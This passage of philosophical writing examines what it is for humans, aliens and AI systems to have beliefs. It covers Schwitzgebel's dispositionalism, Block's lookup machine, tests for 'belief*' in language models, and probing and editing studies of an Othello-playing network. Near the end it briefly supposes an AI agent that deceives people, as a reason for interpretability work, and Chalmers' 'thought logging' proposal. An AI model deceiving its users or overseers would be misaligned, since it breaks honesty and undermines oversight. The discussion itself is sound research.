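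Some critics complain that this is unscientific, since a proper science would study what underlies the dispositions. Schwitzgebel replies that this would produce a cognitive science of humans, or perhaps of mammals. A general account of belief has to allow for aliens and machines too. Nobody thinks personality psychologists are unscientific because they study traits at the surface.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also doubts that what lies underneath is as simple as representationalists suppose. He asks them which representation governs a given action. When Joe walks to the fridge, he could be relying on a stored "there's beer in the fridge", "there's lager in the fridge", or "there's something to drink in the kitchen". Our ordinary explanations of Joe's action don't favour one of these over the others.

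In his blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) turns this into a dilemma for representationalists. If they count Joe as storing "there's beer in the fridge" whenever he has the relevant dispositions, they are effectively dispositionalists. If they mean something more specific about how his mind works, they are making a risky bet about its design. The second option is less damaging than it sounds, because the bet could turn out to be right. Schwitzgebel allows in the comments that if the representational picture of the mind turned out to be perfectly correct, there would be stronger scientific reasons for using "belief" in the representationalists' way.

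### Geraldine's son

People often match a stereotype only in part. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her husband, and she criticizes a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter takes drugs. But she is afraid when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel thinks Geraldine is in between believing that her son smokes and not believing it. In another of his examples, Juliet says that all races are equally beautiful and argues for it with conviction, yet she responds more warmly to pictures of conventional white beauty. A man who sincerely calls women his equals but never listens to one in a meeting would be a similar case.

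These cases differ from ordinary uncertainty. Someone 60 per cent confident that her son smokes would hedge all the time, whereas Geraldine is certain at lunch and just as certain of the opposite at two in the morning. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks that an accurate description of her says when she reacts in each way. Which shorter description is adequate depends on why we want one. For someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, it is enough to say that she believes in equal beauty, but a casting director considering her should be told more. On his account, there is no further fact about what Juliet *really* believes beyond the full description.

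Representationalists dispute this last claim. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that people keep beliefs in separate stores, so two inconsistent beliefs can persist because nothing brings them together. David Lewis reported once believing that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On this view, Geraldine believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, even while she is at work and thinking about neither. Which belief she draws on depends on the situation.

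Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think Schwitzgebel's cases differ in kind. A man who can recall an old friend's name only when he sees it on a list has stored the name but has trouble retrieving it. Someone who feels sure of God in church and doubts him in the seminar room has conflicting beliefs. Juliet's warmer response to some faces may come from a part of her mind that her conscious opinions don't affect. Schwitzgebel describes all these people as partly matching a stereotype, which is true but misses how they differ. The differences also matter in practice, because a hint will help the man with the forgotten name but is unlikely to change Juliet.

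It doesn't follow that Geraldine "really" has two beliefs. Moore and Botterill warn against confusing the question of whether a person has a representation with that of what she really believes. They accept that the second question may have no definite answer if the representation affects only some of what she does. This brings them close to Schwitzgebel on the ordinary meaning of "believes", though they explain the mixed behaviour in a way he does not.

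### What stored representations explain

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue more broadly that psychologists have discovered a good deal about how beliefs work, and that only stored representations explain these findings. One of their examples is an old card-sorting experiment. People are faster and make fewer mistakes when told to make a pile of the spades and clubs than when told to make a pile of the cards that are non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though the piles are the same. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, people given the second instruction represent the task with two negations, so after recognising a spade they still have to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that people are disposed to sort at different speeds under the two instructions, but can't explain why.

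This experiment is a problem for Stalnaker because he can distinguish beliefs only by the possibilities they pick out, and "sort the spades and clubs" and "sort the non-diamonds and non-hearts" describe the same possible outcomes. Schwitzgebel can distinguish the two groups' beliefs without appealing to inner representations, because the groups would say different things if asked what they were doing, and different words would run through their heads. But he still needs another theory to explain the difference in speed.

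In a second result, on inference, participants read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice it. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind applies a rule of logic to the form of a stored sentence. The finding is good evidence that something inside people distinguishes "if 3 then 8" from "if 8 then 3". But a dispositionalist would also expect it, since people who believe that if there is a 3 there is an 8 should be ready to infer the 8 from the 3 but not the reverse.

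They put the most weight on how beliefs change. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a very dull job, turning knobs a quarter-turn at a time until the knobs were back where they started. The researchers then paid the participants either $1 or $20 to tell others waiting outside that it had been fun. Afterwards, the people paid $1 rated the task higher than those paid $20.

The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie and $1 was not. Someone who lied for a dollar had evidence that she was a bad person, which conflicted with her belief that she was a good one. The conflict was unpleasant, and she resolved it by coming to believe that the task had been fun and so she had not lied. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think Geraldine is harsh about her friend's parenting for a similar reason. If they are right, beliefs conflict with and change one another according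 to psychological laws, and it is hard to see how patterns of behaviour could do that.

The ratings don't show what went on inside anyone. A dispositionalist can state the same law by saying that people who have lied for very little tend to start praising what they lied about. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would object that this only restates what we wanted explained, and I think most readers will agree with them that an explanation in terms of inner states would be better. Schwitzgebel can accept such an explanation, but he won't accept their further principle that belief *is* whatever does the explaining.

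Scientific discoveries sometimes tie a word to an inner structure and sometimes leave it tied to outward signs. After chemists identified gold as an element, "gold" meant only that element, not everything yellow and shiny. But "fever" still means a high temperature, whichever infection causes it. Experiments on cards and knobs can show whether there is an inner structure behind belief, but not whether we should use "belief" like "gold" or like "fever".

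### Socrates and the hemlock

Moore and Botterill also object, without relying on experiments, that beliefs store information, and that what a person does with the information depends on everything else about her. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates thought so and drank. Someone who believes it is half past six in the morning may leap out of bed to catch a train or pull up the duvet. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly leads people to do anything. They argue that Schwitzgebel's examples work because most of us feel similarly about beer. A teetotaller who found beer in the fridge might throw it out at once.

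Traits, unlike beliefs, incline people to act by themselves. A greedy man is inclined to take the last slice of cake, and other motives have to hold him back. Believing that the cake is on the table doesn't incline him to do anything unless he also wants something. Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel's account to defining the distance between two places by the travel time between them, with a separate figure for each means of transport and a special exception for limping.

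Schwitzgebel has an answer, since he never claimed that the list of dispositions was short. A woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous might wear them to put off a suitor. He counts this as part of her belief, and says that everyday psychology lets us add new items to the list as we think of them. But how do we know what to add? We recognise that wearing the dungarees belongs on the list, even though it doesn't resemble refusing to wear them, because it makes sense for someone who wants to be repulsive, if the dungarees *are* hideous.

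The dispositions belong together because they would all serve the believer's desires, whatever those are, if the dungarees were hideous, and not because they fit a stereotype. This is Stalnaker's definition again. It easily handles Socrates, who wanted to carry out his sentence and did what would achieve that if the cup held hemlock. Moore and Botterill's objection therefore succeeds against stereotypes but not against dispositionalism itself, although the circularity between belief and desire remains. Hunter's complaint that the same act can show different beliefs also has less force against a definition that lists no particular acts.

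### A machine with every answer

The alien has rich experiences and presumably a complicated brain. It is much harder to accept that a system believes something when it behaves perfectly but has almost nothing going on inside. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they work differently.

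His example was an imaginary machine for holding typed conversations. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party sounds like an ordinary, sensible person. When a judge types her first line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that line and types the next one. When she answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would sound like a sensible person throughout, but Block thought it obvious that it had no intelligence of its own, since all it did was look things up.

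The list would be very long. Suppose the judge types for half of the hour at 40 words a minute, which makes 1,200 words, and has ten sensible choices for each word. She could then type 10¹²⁰⁰ different things, and the machine needs a reply ready for each. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom could store one reply, the machine would run out of atoms once the judge had typed 80 words, which takes her two minutes. Even with only two choices for each word, there would be about 10³⁶¹ possibilities.

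Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine is also a problem for accounts of belief. It will say that Paris is the capital of France, use that fact when the judge asks for help with a holiday, and express surprise if she says the government has moved to Lyon. For that hour, it has the verbal dispositions of someone who believes that Paris is the capital, yet most people will still feel that it believes nothing.

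Pointing out that no such machine could exist doesn't much help Schwitzgebel, who is interested in what is conceivable. He accepts that on a purely behavioural account a lump of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow acted exactly like a believer, and he doesn't treat the impossibility of such a lump as an objection. The size of the table does matter for judging real systems. A language model that stores a trillion numbers has too few to hold conversations by looking each one up, so it must reuse the same stored material in different conversations. An hour of good conversation is therefore strong evidence, in the actual world, that a system is not like Block's. A dispositionalist can accept that evidence without saying that believing consists in the reuse.

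He could also argue that the machine's dispositions don't match a person's. It stops responding when the hour is over. And if the judge asks whether it is raining outside, the machine will give the same answer in any weather, because the programmers wrote it long before. This matters on Stalnaker's account, since no state of the machine indicates rain. The reply appeals to the machine's connection to the world, not its architecture. But Block could give the machine a camera and a list of responses to every sequence of pictures, which would make the table much larger without making the machine any less mechanical.

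Schwitzgebel's own account offers another response. If the machine has no experiences, it lacks all the phenomenal dispositions of a believer and is an in-between case at best. But its behaviour is just like a person's, so our only reason for thinking it has no experiences is how it works. Architecture therefore still matters, though indirectly. Schwitzgebel can reply, as he did about the extravert's switch, that what produces a state need not be what the state consists in. This seems right, but it still gives Block most of what he wanted, which is two systems with the same outward behaviour, only one of which believes, because they work differently.

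The machine can behave as if it had drawn a conclusion, though it never seems to draw one and so might appear to lack the cognitive dispositions. Suppose the judge mentions that all her cats are black and that Tom is one of them. The machine then moves to a part of its list where it calls Tom black whenever his colour comes up. For Schwitzgebel, a cognitive state is only a stand-in for dispositions to behave and to experience, and reaching that part of the list has the same effect on behaviour as concluding that Tom is black. Anyone who insists that a real inference must combine two separately stored pieces of information is appealing to the machine's inner structure, not its dispositions.

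The remaining option is to accept that the machine has beliefs. Someone who cares only about behaviour can consistently do this, and if we ever met the machine, we would find it convenient to talk that way. For anyone who can't accept it, the only replies that work against every version of the machine depend on what happens inside it, whether experience or processing.

### Belief with an asterisk

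Schwitzgebel thinks we are unlikely to agree any time soon about whether machines are conscious, and on his account we therefore won't agree about whether they believe anything. But we will still need to talk about what they are likely to say and do. He proposes a new term, "belief*", for a state with the behavioural side of belief and no commitment to experience. A language model has the belief* that P if it meets these conditions:

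1. When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently outputs P or something similar.
2. When P bears on something else it is writing, it frequently outputs P or text that fits with P. If P supports Q, for example, it will draw on P when the question is about Q.
3. It rarely denies P or outputs text that would read as ignorance of P if a person had written it. The same goes for anything that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
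4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

He means the conditions to be loose, like the criteria for a personality trait, and adds that others could refine them. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and arrived at cobalt, the correct answer. He concluded that it had no belief* on the subject. ChatGPT 4.5 kept changing its answer about whether waffles are better than eggs, but both models answered consistently about Paris. These models are now old, so the examples are more useful for showing how to apply the test than for judging what current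 models believe*. Measuring how consistent a model's answers are takes more systematic experiments.

Block's machine would easily pass the test. Condition 4 mentions a state inside the model, but requires only that the state make certain outputs easier, and a place in a list can do that. So belief* doesn't answer Block, and Schwitzgebel didn't design it to. It is a tool for predicting what a system will do.

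Schwitzgebel expects that people will soon forget the asterisk. A nursing robot might leave a patient's pills in a drawer, and somebody might move them while it is away. If the robot then found the drawer empty at pill time and asked whether anyone had moved the pills, it would be natural to say that it thought they were there. He predicts that after enough cases like this the word "believe" will change its meaning, and asking whether the robot "really" believes will sound like a philosopher's quibble. He thinks that in our present language, a robot without experiences would be a perfect believer* but only an in-between believer.

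His reason for making experience part of belief is again practical. We want to know what our friends privately think and whether they would be nervous or pleased, as well as what they would do. If someone behaved in every way as though she found plaid dungarees hideous but felt a secret thrill at the sight of them, we would hesitate to say she believed they were hideous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are not convinced that belief needs experience. They think that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could know that the aliens had beliefs while having no idea whether they were conscious.

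I find both examples persuasive, and they are compatible. A secret thrill is evidence against the belief, whereas the aliens may have no feelings on the matter. An account could treat contrary experiences as evidence against a belief without requiring a believer to have any experiences. Schwitzgebel wouldn't object strongly, since he says we often care more about what people do than about their inner lives.

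### Which theories let a language agent believe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini examine what each of the main theories of belief implies about language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans. Their chief example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated village called Smallville. Each agent keeps a file of sentences about what it has observed. It uses the language model to pick out the important ones, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went round the village inviting everyone, asked them what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

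| Theory | What belief requires | Does the agent believe? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism without experience | Tendencies to act and to enter other mental states | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that beliefs and desires make sense of | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | The same tendencies, and tendencies to have experiences | A borderline case, if it isn't conscious |
| Representationalism | Inner states that have content and cause behaviour | Yes |
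| Functionalism based on common sense | States that do what people ordinarily take beliefs to do | Yes |
| Functionalism based on human psychology | States that do what psychologists find human beliefs do | Perhaps not |

Representationalism is the surprising entry in this table because it usually seems the most demanding theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the agent's file contains sentences that are true or false and that affect what the agent does. The agent's inner language is plainly English, whereas philosophers have argued for decades about whether people think in an inner language at all.

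But the problems of tacit belief and of access come back, even for an agent whose memory anyone can read. The file contains a sentence about the party, but presumably none to the effect that guests can't come to a party they haven't heard of. The agent still acts as if it believed this, so whatever makes it do so is in the language model, not the file. A sentence in the file may also have no effect, if the program never selects it as relevant. A representationalist can say that the agent believes the sentences in its file when they guide it, but for everything else he has to look inside the language model, which contains no English sentences.

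Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum belong in the last row. They hold that beliefs are relations to representations, and they identify those relations by the laws of human psychology, such as our tendency to feel discomfort when evidence contradicts what we believe. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, thinks it unlikely that language models meet criteria of this kind, and sees this as a reason to ask what we want a theory of belief for. Vertebrate eyes detect light with one type of cell, and insects and molluscs use another that responds in the opposite way. A theory of vertebrate vision should mention the first type, but a theory of animal vision has to be more general. Similarly, a theory of human belief can include our discomfort at being wrong, but a theory that also covers aliens and machines may have to leave it out.

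Shevlin distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works, from "shallow" ones, which depend much less on it. Mental imagery is a deep concept. Some people report that they never picture anything, yet they do well at tasks in which most people mentally rotate an object. We say that they solve the problem without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of imagery. Nausea is also deep, because it is tied to particular bodily functions. Shevlin classes belief and desire as shallow, because we usually attribute them based on what someone regularly does. We can tell that a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against farming believes that eating meat is wrong without scanning her brain.

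This explains why it can be reasonable to take a chatbot's talk of beliefs more seriously than its talk of feeling sick. But it can't settle the disagreement with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who argue that belief is deep even though we attribute it based on shallow evidence. We also attribute nausea based on shallow evidence, such as what people say and how they look.

A shallow concept of belief may also apply to too many systems. Dennett was willing to say that a chess computer wants to win and has beliefs about how to do it. Shevlin doubts that we would learn much about people or chess computers from what they have in common. The computer's "beliefs" are all about chess and combine only with one another, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people write about and can combine in new ways. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including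 how a state responds to evidence and how freely it can be used in inferences. The chess computer would then rank well below the language model, and its exact position would depend on how it can use the states it has.

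## Game-playing programs: what is stored inside and what is not

In a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Daniel Dennett told a story about a chess program that kept bringing its queen out early. The designer of a rival program had said of it, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because anyone who played the program could count on chasing its queen around the board. But this habit was only a by-product of how the things stored in the program worked together, and none of them meant that it should get its queen out early.

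Fodor held that the beliefs people act on are sentences in an inner language. He couldn't treat the chess program's supposed belief that its queen should come out early as a tacit belief derived from stored ones, because nothing in the program implies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reports that Fodor recognised that the program actually operates on this belief, so it isn't one the program could form but hasn't yet. If the designer was describing a real belief, then some beliefs explain action without being stored representations.

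Fodor replied by distinguishing the rules a program follows from the data it applies them to. A program can't look up every rule, because it would need another rule to apply each one it looked up, and would never get started. Some rules must therefore be built in, but a chess program still has to store the positions of the pieces, because they are the data its rules apply to. Similarly, someone who knows that the shop shuts on Sundays and that today is Sunday will conclude that the shop is shut without consulting an inner statement of the rule of logic she is following. Fodor could therefore treat the program's tendency to bring its queen out early as a matter of rules, and require stored representations only for the thoughts that serve as steps in reasoning.

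### How a queen comes out early

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a program could acquire the habit of bringing its queen out early. It might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon. Or it might try to control the centre with poor tactics that good players exploit, until only a queen move can save its knights. The habit would then depend partly on the opponents and would not appear against weaker players. Finally, the programmer might have written an instruction to bring the queen out early, which the program carries out without representing it in its working memory.

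Even in the last case, Cummins denies that the program believes it should bring its queen out. It is disposed to do so, much as a rubber band is disposed to stretch when pulled. But he thinks the program does represent where the pieces are, because it can use their positions as premises.

Cummins thinks that someone no longer knows a rule once it has become a mere instruction that she executes, which has an awkward consequence for experts. A beginner who repairs appliances may remember that an unplugged machine won't start and infer that she should check the plug, while an expert just checks it. But it would be odd to say that the streetcar driver Jones stopped knowing about Garden Avenue when braking there became automatic. She can still tell a passenger about the stop and plan her break around it, so Cummins would presumably say that she has kept the stored fact as well as the habit.

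A dispositionalist can agree with Cummins about the chess program, but for a different reason. A person who believed that queens should come out early would bring her own out early, advise pupils to do the same, be puzzled by opponents who didn't, and perhaps change her mind after losing enough games. The program has only the first of these dispositions. If a program had all of them but contained no representation of the principle, Fodor would have to deny that it had the belief, while a dispositionalist would have no reason to.

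### A network that has never seen a board

Dennett's chess program recorded the position because a programmer had written it to do so. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for such a record in a network that they had trained on the game of Othello but had not programmed to keep one. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some care.

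The network had eight layers and was built like a small language model. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of square names such as E3 and D3, to predict the next name in each list. They gave it no information about the rules or which squares were next to each other. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with the move C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

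Li and colleagues then used probes to look for information about the board in the network's activity. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately, without changing the network. After each move, the activity at any one layer consists of 512 numbers. They trained probes to predict the true state of each square (black, white or empty) from these numbers, then tested them on examples they had held back.

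A probe can succeed even if the network has not worked out the board. The 512 numbers might contain only a jumbled record of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn to calculate the board from that. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kinds of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing but still preserves some information about the moves. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong, from the best layer to the worst.

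| Type of probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum of the 512 numbers) | 26.7 to 28.9 | 20.4 to 23.1 |
| Nonlinear (a small network with two layers) | 25.4 to 26.4 | 1.7 to 11.3 |

At the seventh layer, the nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares in the trained network and 26.2 per cent in the random one. So the probe could not have recovered the board from just any record of the moves, and its lower error rate in the trained network must be due to training.

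The linear probes did badly because they were trained to detect the wrong content. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that these probes were more than 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards. This makes sense in hindsight, because the network predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. The result also illustrates Egan's distinction between vehicle and content. Li and colleagues were examining the right vehicle, but it was easy to read with linear probes only for someone who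 guessed that it represented discs by player instead of by colour.

### Changing the board from inside

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. A dentist can tell from stained teeth that a patient smokes, but the stains don't cause the smoking. Li and colleagues edited the network's internal representation of the board to test whether the network used it.

They gave the network part of a game and chose a square, such as E6. They then adjusted the activity at a middle layer in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed from a white disc to a black one. They made the same change after the network computed each later layer, up to the last, because those layers also draw on activity that still reflects the real game. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

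For an edited board with nine legal moves, the researchers took the nine moves that the network rated most likely, then counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors. Its predictions from before the edit would have averaged 2.68 errors if judged against the edited boards. In another 1,000 cases, the researchers created boards that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network can't have learned which moves are legal on those boards by memorising games, since no game leads to them.

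*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells an analogy of Li's. Two friends play Othello by an open window, calling out their moves, and a crow outside begins to call out legal moves too. The friends find that the crow has laid out seeds on the windowsill in the pattern of the board. The seeds might have nothing to do with its calls, so one of the friends rearranges them while the crow is away. When the crow returns, it calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

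The edits matter more than the decoding because they show that the activity guides the predictions, whereas a probe shows only that it carries information. Researchers can also use edits to produce a mistake, by changing the network's record of the board while keeping the list of moves the same. The network then predicts moves that would be legal if the altered record were right. Researchers produced a similar error in the ants in Tunisia by carrying them away from the feeder, which left their home vectors unchanged but now wrong. In both cases, the simplest explanation of the behaviour is an inner state that is inaccurate about something.

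### One board or many rules

The network might store a single representation of the board and use it for every prediction, or rely on hundreds of shortcuts, each covering a few squares. Singh and colleagues looked for shortcuts among the 2,048 neurons of one kind in a layer that helps to select legal moves. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the answers to a short series of questions about the board, such as whether one square is empty and the next holds an opposing disc. For 913 of the neurons, the answers accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity.

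They then tested whether these neurons affect the moves that their rules describe. For each playable square, they chose two patterns of discs that each make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that respond to the first. For squares outside the central 16, the move's probability fell to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions with the first pattern, but in only 0.76 per cent of those with the second. So the neurons contribute to the moves that their rules describe, but the network usually has other ways to find those moves.

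Many of these local rules are for reading a shared board, so they aren't evidence against one. Singh and colleagues think that the earlier layers work out the board and the later ones use it to find legal moves. But some of the updating relies on shortcuts. Singh and colleagues mention a neuron, discovered by other researchers, that marks three squares as the opponent's whenever someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 hold discs of either colour. This must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network presumably correct the errors.

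Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found better evidence of sharing by training networks on two games at once. In one experiment, half of the 40 million games followed the ordinary rules, and half followed a variant in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Editing the network's internal board for one game with a probe trained on the other worked almost as well as using the right probe. Such edits should work poorly if the network has a separate model for each game.

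The network handled disagreements between the games with a small circuit running from the fourth layer through one main component of the fifth. Chawla and colleagues tested this circuit on openings that could belong to either game. Among moves legal in only one game, those legal in ordinary Othello received 48 per cent of the probability. By adjusting the circuit, the researchers could raise this share to 68 per cent or lower it to 1 per cent. Adjusting a similar component outside the circuit in the same way made no difference. They tested only small networks and equal mixtures of two games, so it is unclear whether a model trained on varied text would be organised in the same way.

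Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by testing how trained networks learn a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled others. They did this with 100 sets of labels. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relied on the board would label those lists alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network of the same general type as Li's scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A network with no previous training on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843. Although 99.9 per cent of the Othello-trained network's top predictions were legal moves, learning to predict moves had not made it more inclined to generalise by the board.

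The network seemed to generalise partly by which moves were legal. Its score for telling two different boards apart was 0.458 when they allowed the same next moves and 0.625 when they allowed different ones. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks often recover just enough of the board to work out the next move.

Another of their results supports the opposite conclusion. They trained the networks to identify which colour had more discs, which depends on the whole board and not on the legal moves. The network that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch. This suggests that the first network had learned a good deal about the discs, which it could use for another purpose given suitable training.

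These studies suggest that the network keeps a shared record of the board, which many local rules help to update and read. But the network can't use this record as freely as a person could use their knowledge of a board. Someone who can picture the position can say at once who has more discs, whereas the network needs more training first. The record is similar in this way to the ant's home vector, which the ant may use for little except steering.

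### When an inner state counts as a belief

A language model's inner states may have more varied uses. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider whether such a model marks sentences as true or false inside and uses the marks to decide what to write. They propose four conditions for treating such a mark as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

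- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: they are roughly consistent with one another, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations of sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not".
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the marks, in the way one relies on beliefs, to produce its output.

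Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects what a model takes to be true, because other properties go along with truth in any set of test sentences. The probe might instead have found the sentences that most Westerners believe, or those that are easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that other researchers trained to detect what a model takes to be true. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the tests included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negations. Coherence can't solve the problem by itself, since what most Westerners believe may be fairly coherent too.

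Testing for use requires something like the Othello edits. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers change its inner mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was relying on the mark. But the test is harder to apply than in Othello, because what the model should write depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. An honest adviser and a deceptive one say different things, even though both do better with true beliefs.

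A dispositionalist can accept most of this. Coherence and use resemble Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, which concern how consistently a model answers and whether it draws on one claim when writing about another. But she should reject uniformity, because a model might track truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another, and still answer, infer and act just like a believer. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity goes against the spirit of accounts that don't require inner representations, and that a model with such a piecemeal system would have beliefs in some sense. They adopt the condition because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find.

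Their main reason for looking inside language models was also practical. In 2024 they thought the models did too little for anyone to infer beliefs from behaviour, since the models didn't plan far ahead and had no interest in winning bets. That reason has weakened now that models work as agents on long tasks, though researchers would still have cause to look inside an agent that deceives people.

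### Representations without a verdict on belief

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks the more basic question of whether language models process representations at all, or only memorise text and look it up, as Block's machine does. On Yetman's account, an inner state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it lets the system behave reliably with respect to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

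The first condition has a mathematical definition. The information that an inner state R carries about a feature z is I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H(R) is the uncertainty about R and H(R|z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows z. Swapping R and z gives the same quantity. So if a disc is equally likely to be black or white, a state that always reveals the colour carries one bit of information about it, and a state unrelated to the colour carries none.

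Carrying information is an easy condition to meet, so Yetman adds the other conditions. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because that information doesn't affect what people do when they use the map to get around. The behaviour that a representation guides need not succeed, however. A tourist who always holds the map upside down is still using it, even though she will reliably get lost.

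The Othello network meets all four conditions. The probes found information about the discs, the edits showed that the network exploits this information and that it is part of the mechanism, and the network still predicts legal moves in games unlike those it trained on. This evidence supports Yetman's conclusion more strongly than an argument by elimination, because a system that doesn't look up its answers might still manage without representations. Yetman allows that organisms sometimes do this, relying on reflexes or on continuous feedback between perception and action.

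A dispositionalist can accept Yetman's whole argument, since Yetman takes no position on whether these representations are beliefs. The Othello network shows why that is a separate question. After an edit, we could describe the network as believing that E6 is black or as merely supposing it. These differ in a person, because someone who supposes that a disc is black for the sake of argument won't bet on it. But the network uses its board representation in only one way, so nothing about it could make one description better than the other.

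Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks researchers should try to draw such distinctions in AI systems. He argues that they need to identify whole propositions, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether a system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, since believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal. He proposes a long-term project of "thought logging", which would record a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change, including both those active in its current processing and those dormant in its weights. To avoid debates about whether machines have minds, he also allows for "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have when it registers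 60 degrees and has a target of 70.

Chalmers connects this project to a problem that David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to work out everything a man called Karl believes and desires from the physical facts about him. Davidson's version allowed the interpreter to use only Karl's behaviour. A dispositionalist can welcome a log that draws on both behaviour and internal physical facts, and treat its entries as predictions of what the system would do and conclude in various situations. But she would say that an entry is correct because the system has those dispositions, not because an engineer found a matching state. A log that listed only what Dennett's chess program stored would give the position of every piece, but it would omit the program's tendency to bring its queen out early, which is what an opponent would most want to know.

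### Would any good player need a board?

Li's network stores a board, but a program could predict legal moves without one. The list of moves the network receives already determines where every disc is. A program could keep only that list and check each empty square separately, working out afresh the colours of the discs in line with it, without ever storing the whole board at once. Any successful program must have access to the information about the discs that determines which moves are legal, but that information can take different forms, as with the bank's computer and the combination to its safe.

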